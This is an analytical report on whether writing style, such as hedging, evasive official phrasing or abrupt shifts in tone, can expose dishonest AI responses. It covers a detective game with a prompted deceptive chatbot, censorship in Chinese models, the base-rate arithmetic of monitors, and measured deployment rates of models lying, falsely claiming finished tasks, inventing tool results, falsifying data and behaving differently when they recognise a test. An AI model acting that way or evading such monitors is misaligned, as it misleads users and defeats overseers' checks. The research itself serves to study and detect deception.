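Zhou and colleagues traced models' habit of expressing certainty more often than they hedge to training on human preferences. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (called a reward model) learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with it. Models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before this training, but less often afterwards. One public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82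 and hedges −1.86.

The human preferences behind these scores were much milder. In the public datasets, 5.02% of the rejected texts contained hedges, compared with 4.47% of the preferred ones. People did not favor expressions of certainty either, and slightly preferred plain statements. Training seems to have turned a slight dislike of hedging into a heavy penalty, although the reward model scored only the opening phrase of an answer and might have scored complete answers differently.

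OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 30% chance of being right should guess, because it can expect 0.3 points instead of none. According to PPC Land, the proposed remedy is to instruct models to answer only when they are at least, say, 75% confident, and to deduct points for mistakes. A three-point penalty would match that threshold, since a model that is exactly 75% confident would expect 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 points from answering.

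Some later models decline to answer far more often. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*, which collects figures from developers' own documents, compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on the same test. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, although it also gave slightly fewer right answers (22%, compared with 24%). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, declined 26.6% of the questions on a different test, while Claude Mythos 5 declined only 5.7%. There is no steady trend. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, was more accurate than its predecessor but had a higher hallucination rate.

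Declining to answer is different from hedging, so these figures do not show how often current models write "probably" in an ordinary reply. Journalists have the impression that wrong answers still sound confident. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that models may be making fewer errors while presenting the remaining ones in polished, confident language. It also mentions a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery. Because this change in tone is a reaction to the user, a monitor would have to look for it across a conversation instead of within one response.

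### The 34% claim

*Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, a post by Yaseen on a website for programmers, gives a popular statistic that models are 34% more likely to use words such as "definitely" and "certainly" when they are wrong than when they are right. This is the opposite of the usual finding. If it were true, a monitor should flag confidence instead of hedging.

Yaseen names no study, model or dataset for the figure, and no published study is known to report it. Yaseen also casts doubt on it a few paragraphs later by describing models that make things up with "no change in tone whatsoever". The best available data suggest the opposite. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 17% of wrong answers contained an expression of certainty, compared with 20% of all answers, so these expressions must have been more common in right answers.

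Even if the 34% figure were true, it would be of little practical use. If 10% of right answers contained "definitely" or a similar word, 34% more would mean that 13.4% of wrong answers did. A monitor that flagged those words would catch about one error in seven and flag right answers at almost the same rate. The claim should not be relied on unless a source for it is found.

### A warning or a disclosure

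A hedge is a modest reason to check an answer for errors, but it may be reassuring about the model's honesty, because hedging a shaky claim lets the reader know that it is shaky.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It hedges 200 of its answers, of which 80 are wrong, and states the other 800 plainly, of which another 80 are wrong. Ten of the wrong answers it states plainly are lies. A monitor that flags every hedge catches half of the errors, but none of the lies, and the model had already marked all 80 of the errors it catches as doubtful. If the operator then treats each flag as a fault, and the developer trains the model to avoid faults, the easiest way for the model to improve is to drop the hedges. All 160 errors would remain, and nothing in their wording would distinguish them from the right answers.

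Missing hedges can mislead readers. Zhou and colleagues showed people difficult questions about capital cities, together with the opening words of an imaginary chatbot's answers. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. They took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Some groups then played 50 rounds with feedback. Early on, the chatbot gave one group five wrong answers in confident language and another group five right answers with needless hedges. In the later rounds, when its language was accurate for both groups, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98% of the time. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that a missing hedge does more lasting harm to readers' judgment than a needless one. In a related study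 reported by UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and wording that expressed uncertainty helped them judge it better.

An honest hedge can still mislead if the model and the reader take it to mean different probabilities. Fortune (2026) describes research on how models and people translate words like "likely" into probabilities. For instance, a model might use "likely" for something with an 80% chance, while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. The reader would then trust the answer less than the model's estimate warrants.

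Some hedges give the reader no useful information. "The inquiry probably blamed a lamp" gives the reader a claim to check and a fair idea of how much to trust it. "It would appear that the relevant authorities conducted a comprehensive review", from the mill response, hedges a statement so vague that it hardly matters whether it is true. The sentences differ in what they claim, so a program that counts hedges will score them alike. Human liars do not hedge more than truth-tellers. Whether models hedge more when told to deceive is a separate question from whether they hedge when they are wrong.

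An honesty monitor may do better to look for missing hedges. If a reasoning trace contains "guess" and "stuck" but the model then states its answer as fact with 95% confidence, the model has withheld a doubt it had just expressed. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues recorded both the traces and the confidence scores, so their data could be used to count such cases. A monitor would still have to check whether the model settled the doubt in between, because a model can start with a guess, test it, and be justifiably confident by the end.

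## Style when language models lie or evade

The evidence that style can reveal dishonesty is stronger when someone has given the model a reason to mislead. Researchers did this in a detective game by telling one of two chatbots that it could lie. Chinese developers have done something comparable on a far larger scale by training their models to give approved answers to politically sensitive questions.

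### A detective game

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that visitors played over three days at an Italian-language science festival. The player reads a short case file, such as one about an insulting email sent from the festival's account, and then asks two chatbots up to four questions each. Both run on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One is instructed always to tell the truth, while the other plays the culprit and may lie to avoid being caught. Neither sees the other's conversation. At the end, the player shuts down the one that seems guilty.

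Players finished 415 games and picked the deceiver in 235 of them, or 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Their tactics didn't help much. Players accused a chatbot outright in 37.1% of games and were right in 50.6% of those, compared with 60.2% of games without an accusation. Players who asked about details such as timestamps also did slightly worse than those who didn't. Neither gap is quite large enough to rule out chance.

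The two chatbots did write differently, as counts from 2,269 answers show.

| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Share with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses ("...") | 0.004 | 0.024 |

All these differences except the last are statistically significant, but the tests treat answers from the same game as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

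The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the four measures, and it identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games. The chatbots' questions to the player contributed most to its accuracy, followed by hedges. Simply choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, more often than the players were. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players concentrated on what the chatbots claimed and overlooked how they said it.

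When GPT-4.1 hedged more in its lies, it may have been imitating how people expect liars to sound, since its instructions cast it as a guilty suspect under interrogation. It was not reproducing how people lie, because human liars do not hedge more than truth-tellers.

### From the game to a monitor

The classifier's task was easier than a monitor's. It could compare two chatbots and knew that exactly one was deceptive, whereas a monitor usually has one response and no such guarantee. Choosing the more suspicious of two, one honest and one deceptive, is essentially what AUC measures, so 75.6% is roughly an AUC of 0.76. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves with equal spread, that figure can be converted to an effect size:

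d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.756) = 1.41 × 0.69 = 0.98

Here Φ⁻¹(0.756) is the point on a standard bell curve with 75.6% of the area to its left. If d is 0.98, a classifier that judged one chatbot at a time would be right about 69% of the time, assuming honest and deceptive chatbots were equally common. If its cutoff flagged 10% of the honest chatbots, it would catch about 38% of the deceptive ones.

Even this estimate is probably generous. It relies on a whole conversation, which averaged two or three answers from each chatbot. In 64.8% of games the player also asked both chatbots many of the same questions, so comparing their answers removed much of the question's effect on style. A single hedge is much weaker evidence. A monitor that flagged every answer containing one would flag 29.8% of the deceiver's answers and 16.6% of the truthful agent's. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 56.6% of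 the time, the same as the players.

A more serious problem is that the strongest cue, asking a question back, may partly show that GPT-4.1 follows instructions. The paper prints its prompts in full. In the email case, the deceiver's instructions are to "divert without giving a direct answer" if the detective asks how it sent the message. In a second case, about stolen bank passwords, they are to "divert the conversation without directly lying". Asking a question back is an obvious way to divert. The truthful agent in the email case has to say more, because its prompt adds "if you omit something, explain why". A fairer test would give the deceiver its secret and its goal but no advice on how to hide the secret.

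The deceiver was free to tell the truth, but all its answers were labeled deceptive because of its role, including honest replies to harmless questions. As a result, the measured differences probably understate the true difference between lies and honest answers. It also leaves unclear whether the extra hedges appeared in the lies. The deceiver was prompted to use diversion at the critical moments, so the game is better evidence about evasion than about lying.

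Some of the hedges may not have expressed doubt either. The list of 19 Italian expressions includes "potrebbe" ("could" or "might"), which a guilty chatbot would naturally use to suggest that somebody else could have broken into the account. It also includes "non ricordo" ("I don't remember"), which in an interrogation is closer to evasion than to hedging.

The results come from one model, one language and three invented cases. Players did worse than chance (46.7%) on the third case, in which a villain impersonates a superhero, though the differences between cases were not statistically significant. Candussio and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on games drawn from the same cases, so its score of 75.6% doesn't show how it would do on a new case, let alone on a model that deceives without being told to.

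The researchers also did not look for stylistic breaks. They compared the average style of two speakers, whose answers of about 70 words are too short for most measures of change within a response. A researcher with the transcripts could instead compare a chatbot's answers about the crime with its own answers to neutral questions. This would be closer to what a monitor needs, though two or three answers per chatbot is a small baseline.

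*Beyond Belief* (2026), a second experiment with prompted models, found a different cue. It compared neutral text with misinformation that the same models wrote on request about the same topics. The misinformation contained 0.90 to 1.68 vague references per paragraph, such as "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months", while the neutral text contained none. These phrases resemble the "relevant authorities" in the mill response and fit the theory that liars avoid details someone could check.

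However, a request for misinformation also calls for a different kind of text. An invented story about a town needs residents and officials, while a neutral summary of the topic may not. The misinformation also used words that were 0.18 to 1.08 letters shorter on average, so it became less like official prose even as it became vaguer. A monitor that checked only for formal language would have missed it.

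### Official answers from Chinese models

Political censorship is a better test in one respect, because the researchers studying it did not tell the models to mislead anyone. China's rules for generative AI require developers to uphold "core socialist values". According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, a developer seeking approval to release a model must submit 2,000 test questions. The model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A stock official answer is a safe way to pass, since it stays within the limits without being a refusal.

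The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, described the effect on DeepSeek's models in June 2025. It used data from SpeechMap, a nonprofit that put 50 sensitive questions about China to several Chinese models in three languages. Another AI model sorted the responses into complete answers, evasive ones and outright denials. For questions in Chinese, the share of complete answers fell sharply over three versions:

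| DeepSeek version | Released | Complete answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 52% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 30% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% |

The 2% figure represents one answer out of 50. Most of the other responses from R1-0528 were evasive, and many were what the China Media Project calls template responses, which read like statements from Party representatives and include slogans such as "Tibet is an inalienable part of China". The evasion extended beyond questions about China. R1-0528 gave a detailed answer when asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that China "does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States".

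That reply is an evasion on any definition, and its wording makes this clear. But the SpeechMap figures can't be used to estimate how often evasions can be recognized by their wording. The sorting model's input included the slogans, which may have partly influenced its decision to label these responses "evasive". If so, a detector of official phrases would score well against the labels because they were partly based on the same phrases. The figures also depend on the language of the question. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1.

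### Tests on 2026 models

In April 2026, CEIAS asked four newer Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, from their cuisine to their treatment of protesters. Few of the questions were about China, but on sensitive topics Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 replaced its answer with official Chinese positions in about a third of cases, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. On cuisine, geography and most economic subjects, all four models gave normal answers unless the question was about Taiwan.

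CEIAS then repeated the questions in Mandarin. The figures below show how often material about China replaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

One of Kimi's answers switches abruptly from Australia to China. The question was how Australia views the international order, and the answer begins by describing Australia as "dedicated to maintaining world peace and stability". The next sentence turns to the Communist Party, under whose leadership "China consistently upholds peaceful development". The rest is about China and its friendly relations with Australia.

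This is the clearest example of the pattern that a break-based monitor would look for, but it would be harder to measure than it looks. The sentence about Australia already sounds like a diplomatic communiqué. The subject then changes and Party slogans appear, but a measure of formality or sentence length might barely change. The opening is also a poor baseline for judging the rest because it is only one sentence long.

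Many of the diverted answers probably contain no break in style, since about 68% of the 551 that CEIAS flagged were complete diversions from the question. A monitor could still detect these by comparing their style with that of the model's answers on other subjects, because the model writes about food in ordinary prose.

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, an Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service report that inspired the CEIAS experiment, describes how DeepSeek answered questions about Estonia. DeepSeek discussed the restoration of independence in 1991 and the "Bronze Night" events of 2007 in fairly neutral terms, but its answers became more ideological and evasive as the questions approached the present. A single answer covering Estonia's history since 1991 might therefore change style partway through, though the report doesn't test this.

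The CEIAS results have some of the same weaknesses as SpeechMap's. Anthropic's Claude scored the answers, and the top score was for text that resembled official rhetoric, so wording again helped determine the labels. CEIAS also asked each model each question only once per language. It sent the questions through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies that may add their own instructions.

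### Why the wording is recognizable

Official phrasing works as a signal for these models because they draw on a narrow set of answers. CEIAS found the same few phrases across models and countries, including "non-interference in internal affairs", "win-win cooperation" and Xi Jinping's signature slogan, "community with a shared future for mankind". An operator could search for a short list of such phrases and check each match by eye. There would be few false positives, because the phrases are rare in answers about topics such as Kenyan press freedom.

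Nearly identical answers to a repeated question can also be a sign of evasion. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek twice why China had imprisoned the journalist Zhang Zhan. Both times, it gave nearly the same reply, which praised the country's "independent judiciary" and never named her. This repetition would mislead a detector that samples several answers and treats agreement as a sign of truth, because the model has learned to evade the question.

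Some evidence suggests that a distinct internal state lies behind these answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and describes researchers turning it up and down to test its effect. If a single feature controls these answers, that could explain why they sound so alike. It would also make them unusual, because there is no reason to expect a model that lies about a failed coding task to use the same feature or phrases.

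Casademunt and colleagues, who also tested lie detectors on censored models, got more truthful answers by changing how they prompted the models or by training them on general examples of honesty. At least some of the information missing from the evasive answers was therefore already in the models.

### What DeepSeek-R1 left out

The most detailed study of vocabulary gives much less support to the idea of a shift into official language. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed, and on 20 unrelated topics for comparison. They wrote all the prompts in Chinese and ran them in February and March 2025. Because R1 shows its reasoning trace, they could check whether the model dropped material between the trace and the answer:

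relevance = 100 × (topic keywords in the answer) / (topic keywords in the trace)

If the trace contains four of the topic's keywords and the answer contains two, the relevance is 50.

R1 gave no answer on only 12 topics (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), relevance was zero, meaning the trace discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. None of the 20 comparison topics produced a zero, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a sample of 20 would contain no zeros about one time in ten even if the true rate were 11%. However, relevance was also significantly lower overall on the censored topics than on the comparison topics.

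To estimate what an uncensored answer would have looked like, Qiu and colleagues gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and treated its output as the expected answer. For each word, they counted the topics on which it was less common in the real answer than in the expected one, and the topics on which it was more common. The figures below are for the 360 topics about general issues rather than specific events.

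| Word | Topics where R1 used it less than expected | Topics where R1 used it more than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 18 | 3 |
| Government | 77 | 29 |
| Law | 36 | 17 |
| Innovation | 17 | 49 |
| Enhance | 23 | 55 |
| Influence | 29 | 60 |

R1 used "official", "government" and "law" less than expected, though a reader might think an official style would contain more of them. Qiu and colleagues see traces of propaganda in the words that became more common, because those words are among the 500 most frequent in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. This is weak evidence, since any newspaper often uses words like "influence". On topics about specific events, R1 used "influence" less than expected, the opposite of the result in the table.

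The method may also have created some of the differences. Words that often appeared only in the expected answers include "comment", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which are typical of feedback on an essay. V3 may have produced them because it received a long piece of reasoning without a question and reviewed it. V3 comes from the same company, so it may also have censored some of the expected answers.

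The figures for dropped keywords don't depend on V3, so they are more reliable. A monitor can detect this kind of evasion without measuring style, by comparing the answer with the trace or the question. An answer that omits the topic may still be written in ordinary prose.

### Evasions in ordinary prose

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They sort the wholly inaccurate answers into three types, and their examples of two types would be easy to spot from the style. One model disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist and added that China is a country ruled by law. Another described internet censorship without mentioning any blocking, saying that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". But their example of the third type, fabrication, reads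 like an encyclopedia entry. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a model called him "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology".

Nobody can tell from that sentence whether the model concealed who Liu was or had never learned it. Pan and Xu note that either could cause an inaccurate answer. A monitor that looks for official language would miss the inaccuracy in both cases.

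Such evasions may be more common in newer models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can describe images, mostly with photographs on subjects sensitive in China. "State-aligned framing", meaning a response that advances the Chinese government's account of the subject, became much more common over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

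| Model | Open refusals | State-aligned framing | Median length in characters, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2025) | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

About three-quarters of the state-aligned responses from all nine models replaced something sensitive with something harmless. One described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military parade". Together, three simple detectors based on wording and length missed 83.5% of the state-aligned responses and 97.7% of those with such a substitution.

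This is the best available evidence that wording can fail as a signal, but it does not test register. Yang and colleagues showed that methods designed to catch refusals miss reframing, and a detector built around official phrases might do better. It might work even better on newer models, because the share of state-aligned responses that openly endorse official positions rose from 47% to 75% over the four generations, and those responses are the most likely to contain slogans. Such a detector would not help with the "military parade", though, because an honest caption for a real parade would use the same two words.

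The labels are also uncertain. Three human experts judged 200 of the responses, and any two of them agreed on state-aligned framing only 65% of the time. The AI judge that produced the main figures found fewer than half of the cases that at least two of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher.

Response length is also an unreliable sign of dishonesty. The deceiver in the detective game wrote slightly less than the honest chatbot, and Pan and Xu found that Chinese models gave shorter answers than foreign ones, even with refusals excluded. But later generations of Qwen models wrote about four times as much as earlier ones, while state-aligned framing increased. A monitor that flagged short answers would have flagged Qwen less often as its evasions became more common.

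### Official language without evasion

A model can also use official language without evading anything. If a user asks for a summary of Beijing's position on Taiwan or a translation of a government statement, a good response will contain every phrase on the operator's list. In other cases, the official view may be the only one the model expresses. *Model Audit*, a comparison of nine commercial models, including several from 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro describes China's system as "whole-process people's democracy" even when the question is in English. If a model gives the same answer in both languages and under no pressure, the answer would count as sincere under the usual method of measuring belief, so it is not clearly a lie, though it may be propaganda.

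Asking in Chinese also makes answers more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in every model that *Model Audit* covers, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have no obvious reason to train their models to protect the Chinese government, so the Chinese text in the training data is the likelier cause. A monitor that treated a favorable tone toward the Chinese government as a sign of evasion would flag these models too.

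Ordinary refusals cause another kind of false alarm, because they use stock phrases and often sound formal but are not evasion. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in at least one language and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so a monitor that flagged stock phrases would flag many responses from both. Some refusals are hard to classify. For example, a model that cites a policy of "non-interference" when it refuses to discuss a foreign leader is declining openly, but in the language of a template response. An operator would have to decide whether that counts as evasion before measuring how well a monitor detects evasion.

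The signal can also vary between versions of the same model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed consistently from the mostly Western models used for comparison, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On US politics, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship carried over to smaller models trained on its outputs. That suggests the censorship is part of the model itself, which is hard to reconcile with the Amazon result. Amazon may have changed the model or its instructions. Whatever the reason, an operator would need to test the exact deployment in use.

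None of these studies reports how often a detector of official register would flag honest answers on the same subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* suggests a way to find out. It keeps a political request the same and changes only the country, to China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refuse more often when the country is China. Researchers could make the same swap and measure the style of the answers instead of counting refusals. If a model describes protests in an invented country in plain prose but protests in China in slogans, the subject of protest alone can't explain the difference.

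## False alarms, base rates and the value of style beside other checks

Honest responses frequently change style, often because the user wants them to. The examples below are invented, but each is a routine use of a chatbot.

| Harmless cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Quoted or retrieved text | A casual answer about renting includes a line from the lease: "The Lessee shall not sublet the premises." |
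| A move from explanation to code or law | A friendly account of how sorting works ends in ten lines of Python. |
| A safety notice | Tips on cleaning a bathroom end with "Never mix bleach with ammonia. Ensure adequate ventilation." |
| A change of language | An English answer about ordering coffee in Rome switches to Italian for the phrases to say aloud. |
| A tone the user asked for | The user wants a quick, chatty summary of a billing dispute, then a formal letter of complaint. |
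| Honest doubt about one claim | An answer gives a bridge's length and opening date plainly, then adds that the county engineer may have designed it. |

A monitor can allow for some of these causes. It can skip code and quoted text, identify the language of each sentence, and check whether the user asked for a particular tone. An operator can also give it a list of the developer's standard safety notices to ignore. But the monitor can then miss dishonesty in the text it skips, such as an evasion that consists of a quoted official statement. Models also paraphrase the documents they retrieve, and a paraphrase can keep the source's register without quotation marks to show what was borrowed.

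Filtering can't remove false alarms caused by honest doubt, because the monitor counts the hedges that such doubt produces. To avoid flagging the answer about the bridge, the monitor would have to detect that the model was really unsure who designed it, and a monitor that could detect this would not need to look at the style.

The frequency of harmless style shifts also varies between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which have an excessively discouraging or moralizing tone. A monitor that treated sudden moralizing as suspicious might therefore have flagged the more accurate model more often.

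### From base rate to precision

Suppose a monitor reads N responses, and a share b of them is dishonest. There are then bN dishonest responses and (1 − b)N honest ones. If the true positive rate is T and the false positive rate is F, the monitor flags bTN of the dishonest responses and (1 − b)FN of the honest ones. To get the precision, divide bTN by the total number flagged, and N cancels out:

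precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

In the detective game run by Candussio and colleagues, a monitor that flagged every answer with a hedge would catch 29.8% of dishonest answers (T = 0.298) and wrongly flag 16.6% of honest ones (F = 0.166). If 1% of answers were dishonest, its precision would be 0.00298 / (0.00298 + 0.16434), or about 1.8%. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 298 dishonest ones and 16,434 honest ones.

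The table compares this monitor with two imaginary ones that perform much better.

| Base rate | Hedges (T = 29.8%, F = 16.6%) | T = 60%, F = 10% | T = 60%, F = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 38% |
| 10% | 17% | 40% | 87% |
| 50% | 64% | 86% | 98% |

When dishonesty is rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% raises precision from 5.7% to 38%. Raising the true positive rate from 60% to 100% instead would raise precision only to 9%.

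The formula is easier to interpret as odds. Among flagged responses, the ratio of dishonest to honest ones is the ratio in the whole collection multiplied by T/F. For hedges, T/F is about 1.8, so a flag nearly doubles the odds of dishonesty whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise only from 1 to 99 to about 1.8 to 99. For half of the flagged responses to be dishonest at that base rate, T/F would have to be 99, so a monitor that caught 29.8% of dishonest responses could flag only 0.3% of honest ones.

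A high precision can also be unimpressive. The hedge monitor's precision of 64% is only 14 points better than picking responses at random, because the base rate is 50%.

All the hedge figures come from one artificial setting. Candussio and colleagues told both the truthful and the lying chatbot that the AI judged guilty would be shut off permanently and that its survival depended on convincing the detective. The 16.6% is the hedge rate of an innocent suspect under interrogation. A chatbot helping with a recipe may hedge much less when it is truthful, and may also hedge less when it lies. An operator would have to measure both rates on its own model and traffic before relying on numbers like these.

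The low base rate of lies also makes it hard to detect deception in humans. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), deception is quite rare in everyday communication, and a few prolific liars account for much of it. People who use structured methods can detect deception with about 70% accuracy, which researchers often consider too low for sensitive decisions. If such a method correctly classified 70% of both lies and truths, and 1% of statements were lies, only 2.3% of its accusations would be correct.

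### Checking every boundary

A monitor that looks for breaks gets many chances to raise a false alarm, because it tests every sentence boundary. A 30-sentence response has 29 boundaries. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in an honest response is:

1 − 0.99²⁹ = 0.25

A rule that looks strict at each boundary would therefore flag a quarter of honest responses of this length if the tests were independent. Because windows around neighboring boundaries share sentences, the actual rate could be anywhere from 1%, if the alarms always occurred together, to 29%, if no two ever did. Testing five features at each boundary, with all tests independent, would raise the rate to 77%.

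False alarms also become more common as responses get longer. Under the same assumptions, an honest 10-sentence response has a 9% chance of being flagged, and a 100-sentence one has a 63% chance. Because longer responses also tend to contain more errors, the monitor could seem to detect errors when it is only responding to length.

An operator can fix this by calibrating the monitor on whole responses. The operator would record the largest break in each of several thousand honest responses of similar length, then set the threshold so that only 1% of those breaks exceed it. This method does not require assuming independence.

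However, the stricter threshold makes real breaks harder to find. If the 29 tests were independent, each could have a false alarm rate of only about 1 in 2,900. For scores that follow a bell curve, the cutoff would rise from 2.3 to 3.4 standard deviations. If a real break shifted the average score by 2 standard deviations, the monitor would catch it 37% of the time with the lower cutoff and 8% with the higher one. The cumulative-sum rule described earlier is less affected because it adds up evidence across sentences, but at one false alarm per 340 sentences, it would still flag up to about 9% of honest 30-sentence responses.

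### How often models are dishonest in real use

A monitor's precision depends on how often the model is dishonest in practice. Some of the best figures on this come from OpenAI, in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* analyzed about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and about 200,000 with GPT-5.2 from the preceding December and January. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read each conversation and graded the last response for several kinds of misbehavior. For the kinds in the table, it could also read the reasoning trace.

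| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Presents information as true although the trace indicates that it is not | 268 | 322 |
| Claims to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65 | 207 |

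Williams and colleagues call the misbehavior in the first row "fabricated facts", but their definition is closer to that of a lie because it requires the trace to contradict the response. About 1% of GPT-5.4's responses would be dishonest in at least one of the four ways if no response showed more than one, and about 0.3% if the four overlapped as much as possible. The top two rows of the precision table are therefore the most relevant to this kind of traffic, and in those rows 98% to 99.5% of the hedge monitor's flags are wrong.

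A hedge monitor would be especially bad at catching the misbehavior in the third row, because those responses leave out hedges that an honest response would include.

These rates are estimates. The grader can miss lies that the trace does not reveal, and it can raise false alarms, which matter more when the behavior is rare. If 0.2% of responses were lies and the grader caught them all but also flagged 0.1% of the honest ones, it would report a rate of about 0.3%, and about a third of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with those models, acknowledges that the judge for fabricated facts has lower precision. The study by Williams and colleagues also covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic. It leaves out business accounts, outside developers' applications, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, and includes only users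 who let OpenAI use their data.

The base rate can also change quickly. Misstatements about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For many of the behaviors that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. An operator would have to keep measuring the base rate to know how likely a flag was to be correct.

Ordinary errors are much more common than lies. In OpenAI's 2025 analysis of ChatGPT traffic, 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. The GPT-5 figure is about 15 times the rate at which GPT-5.4 fabricated facts, although the two rates come from different models and graders. When a reviewer investigates a break in style and finds a false claim, the claim is probably an honest mistake.

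### Why test rates are so much higher

Deception rates in tests are often tens or hundreds of times higher. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests models on software development work, the rate of active deception was 49.9% with no special inducement, 55.6% when the prompt offered a reward and 68.5% when it applied pressure. The rate also varied with the language of the prompt, and was 12.8 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max but 5 points higher in Chinese for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6.

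The rate of deception can depend as much on the questions as on the model. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was deceptive in about 5% of its answers on one set of questions and 26% to 31% on MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues that pressures models to lie. The older DeepSeek-R1 was deceptive in more than half of its answers on both sets.

The base rate also depends on how serious a behavior must be to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model continued 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor flagged 13.62% of the tasks for misaligned behavior of severity 1 or 2, such as overstating confidence or success, but only 0.063% for severity 3 or above, such as deleting data without permission. The first rate is more than 200 times the second. Both figures cover all kinds of misaligned behavior, so the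 rate of deception alone would be lower.

Astra's system card also includes an experiment by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs. Apollo does not consider Astra's low rate strong evidence of honesty, because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

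Models can usually recognize a test if asked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were real or tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the examples in every group of standard tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A rate measured in a test may therefore differ from the rate in real use, even when the task looks similar.

Researchers have good reason to choose situations that provoke deception, since they need enough examples to study. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon strategic deception. But when put under pressure, the model was less honest than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. A developer who looked only at the monitoring would have missed this weakness.

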